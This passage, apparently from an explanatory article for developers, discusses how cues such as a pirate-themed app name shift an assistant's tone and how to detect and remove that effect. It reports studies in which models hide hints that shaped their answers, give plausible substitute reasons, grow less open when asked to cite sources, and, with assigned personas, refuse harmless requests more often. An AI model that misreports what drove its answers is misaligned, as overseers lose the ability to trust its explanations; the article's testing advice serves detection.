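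Models often fail to mention even obvious hints that influenced their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) gave 12 reasoning models hints about the answer to a question. When a hint had influenced the answer, the models acknowledged it 70% of the time on average, with a range from 40% to 90%. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) cites an earlier finding that models more readily mention a direct suggestion, such as a professor's opinion, than a less obvious cue in the metadata. An app's name is more like a metadata cue than a direct suggestion.

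A model may also give a different reason that sounds plausible. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, had models judge pairs of loan applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision differed within a pair, it cited religion only 12% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a serious problem in one application and as acceptable in the other. Either explanation would look reasonable to someone who saw only that application.

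The effect of an unmentioned cue is harder to notice than that of an instruction. A developer who asked for a pirate voice can compare each reply with the request. If the developer only chose a pirate name, there is no request to check against and no reason to suspect that the name affects the tone, so a slightly breezy reply about an overdraft looks like the model's ordinary style.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint. This is plausible for tone. A model can reason correctly about a bank fee and choose its greeting only as it writes the final reply, so its reasoning can be accurate without covering tone. Gema and colleagues similarly note that tailoring an answer may take too little thought to need written steps. A developer therefore cannot conclude that the app's name had no effect just because the reasoning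 doesn't mention it.

Asking models to report more fully what influenced them doesn't reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source. Without this instruction, the models followed cues without saying so more often when the cues were in tool data than when they were in user messages. With it, the gap shrank in seven models and grew in four. In some of the seven, it shrank mostly because the models had become less open about cues in the user's message.

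### What a developer can do

The most direct remedy is to state the desired tone, for example "Use a plain, professional tone". Two experiments suggest that a short explicit statement can change an assistant's manner at once. Partway through a long coding session, Ding and colleagues inserted about 78 tokens containing a reminder that the model was an AI assistant and an example of the required answer format. This returned nearly every model to its default manner. Fraile Navarro put Paul's description back into the system prompt, and the agent answered as Paul in all 10 sessions.

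The reason for the first result is less clear. In tests of other strict output formats, inserted text with a similar structure but no mention of the assistant's identity worked as well as the reminder. Part of the benefit may come from any short, orderly exchange, not from the reminder's content.

Telling a model to ignore a theme looks less reliable than telling it how to sound. In Holtzman and West's stories, most models still hinted at a word after being told not to. An instruction to ignore irrelevant information had mixed results in Köprü and colleagues' experiments on mood. OpenAI instructed Codex, a commercial product, not to mention goblins and similar creatures, but the company has not published a comparison of replies with and without that instruction.

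A plain voice also doesn't prove that the persona has gone. When Fraile Navarro contradicted the confused agent, as the original user had done, ordinary conversation resumed in 13 of 37 sessions. In a follow-up, when asked who was speaking, only one of 18 agents that appeared to have recovered still identified primarily as Paul. Similarly, an assistant told to speak plainly might do so but keep the Captain Redbeard persona, which one extra question about who it is could reveal.

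The developer can also remove the cue by using neutral internal names. The database can keep `doubloon_balance` if the code changes the label to `account_balance` before sending the data to the model. Renaming should barely affect the model's understanding, since GPT-4o-mini interpreted programs equally well with neutral placeholders and with the original names in experiments by Shen and colleagues. No one has measured whether renaming changes the model's tone. The app's name is harder to remove because customers may ask about it, but the developer could have the assistant look it up only when needed.

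Removing a cue may not reverse a shift in a conversation already under way. Paul's identity persisted after his description was removed when the earlier chat was rich enough, and a series of pirate replies might likewise sustain a pirate voice. Starting a new conversation avoids this.

The best-supported way to detect an uninstructed shift is a matched-prompt test, which runs the same questions under a plain name and a themed one. Arcuschin and colleagues used paired comparisons of this kind to find influences that the models' explanations left out. A developer can run the questions before and after adding a tone instruction, and again when the underlying model changes. Some of the test conversations should be long, because an instruction that works in the first reply may no longer work by the fiftieth.

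A developer who likes the theme can ask for it, preferably by describing a tone rather than a character. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models with assigned characters at first followed general instructions less well than the same models without them, and were more likely both to comply with harmful requests and to refuse harmless ones. An instruction such as "Use an occasional nautical phrase, but never when a customer is in difficulty" sets a tone without assigning a character, and it rules out the pirate voice where it would do the most harm.
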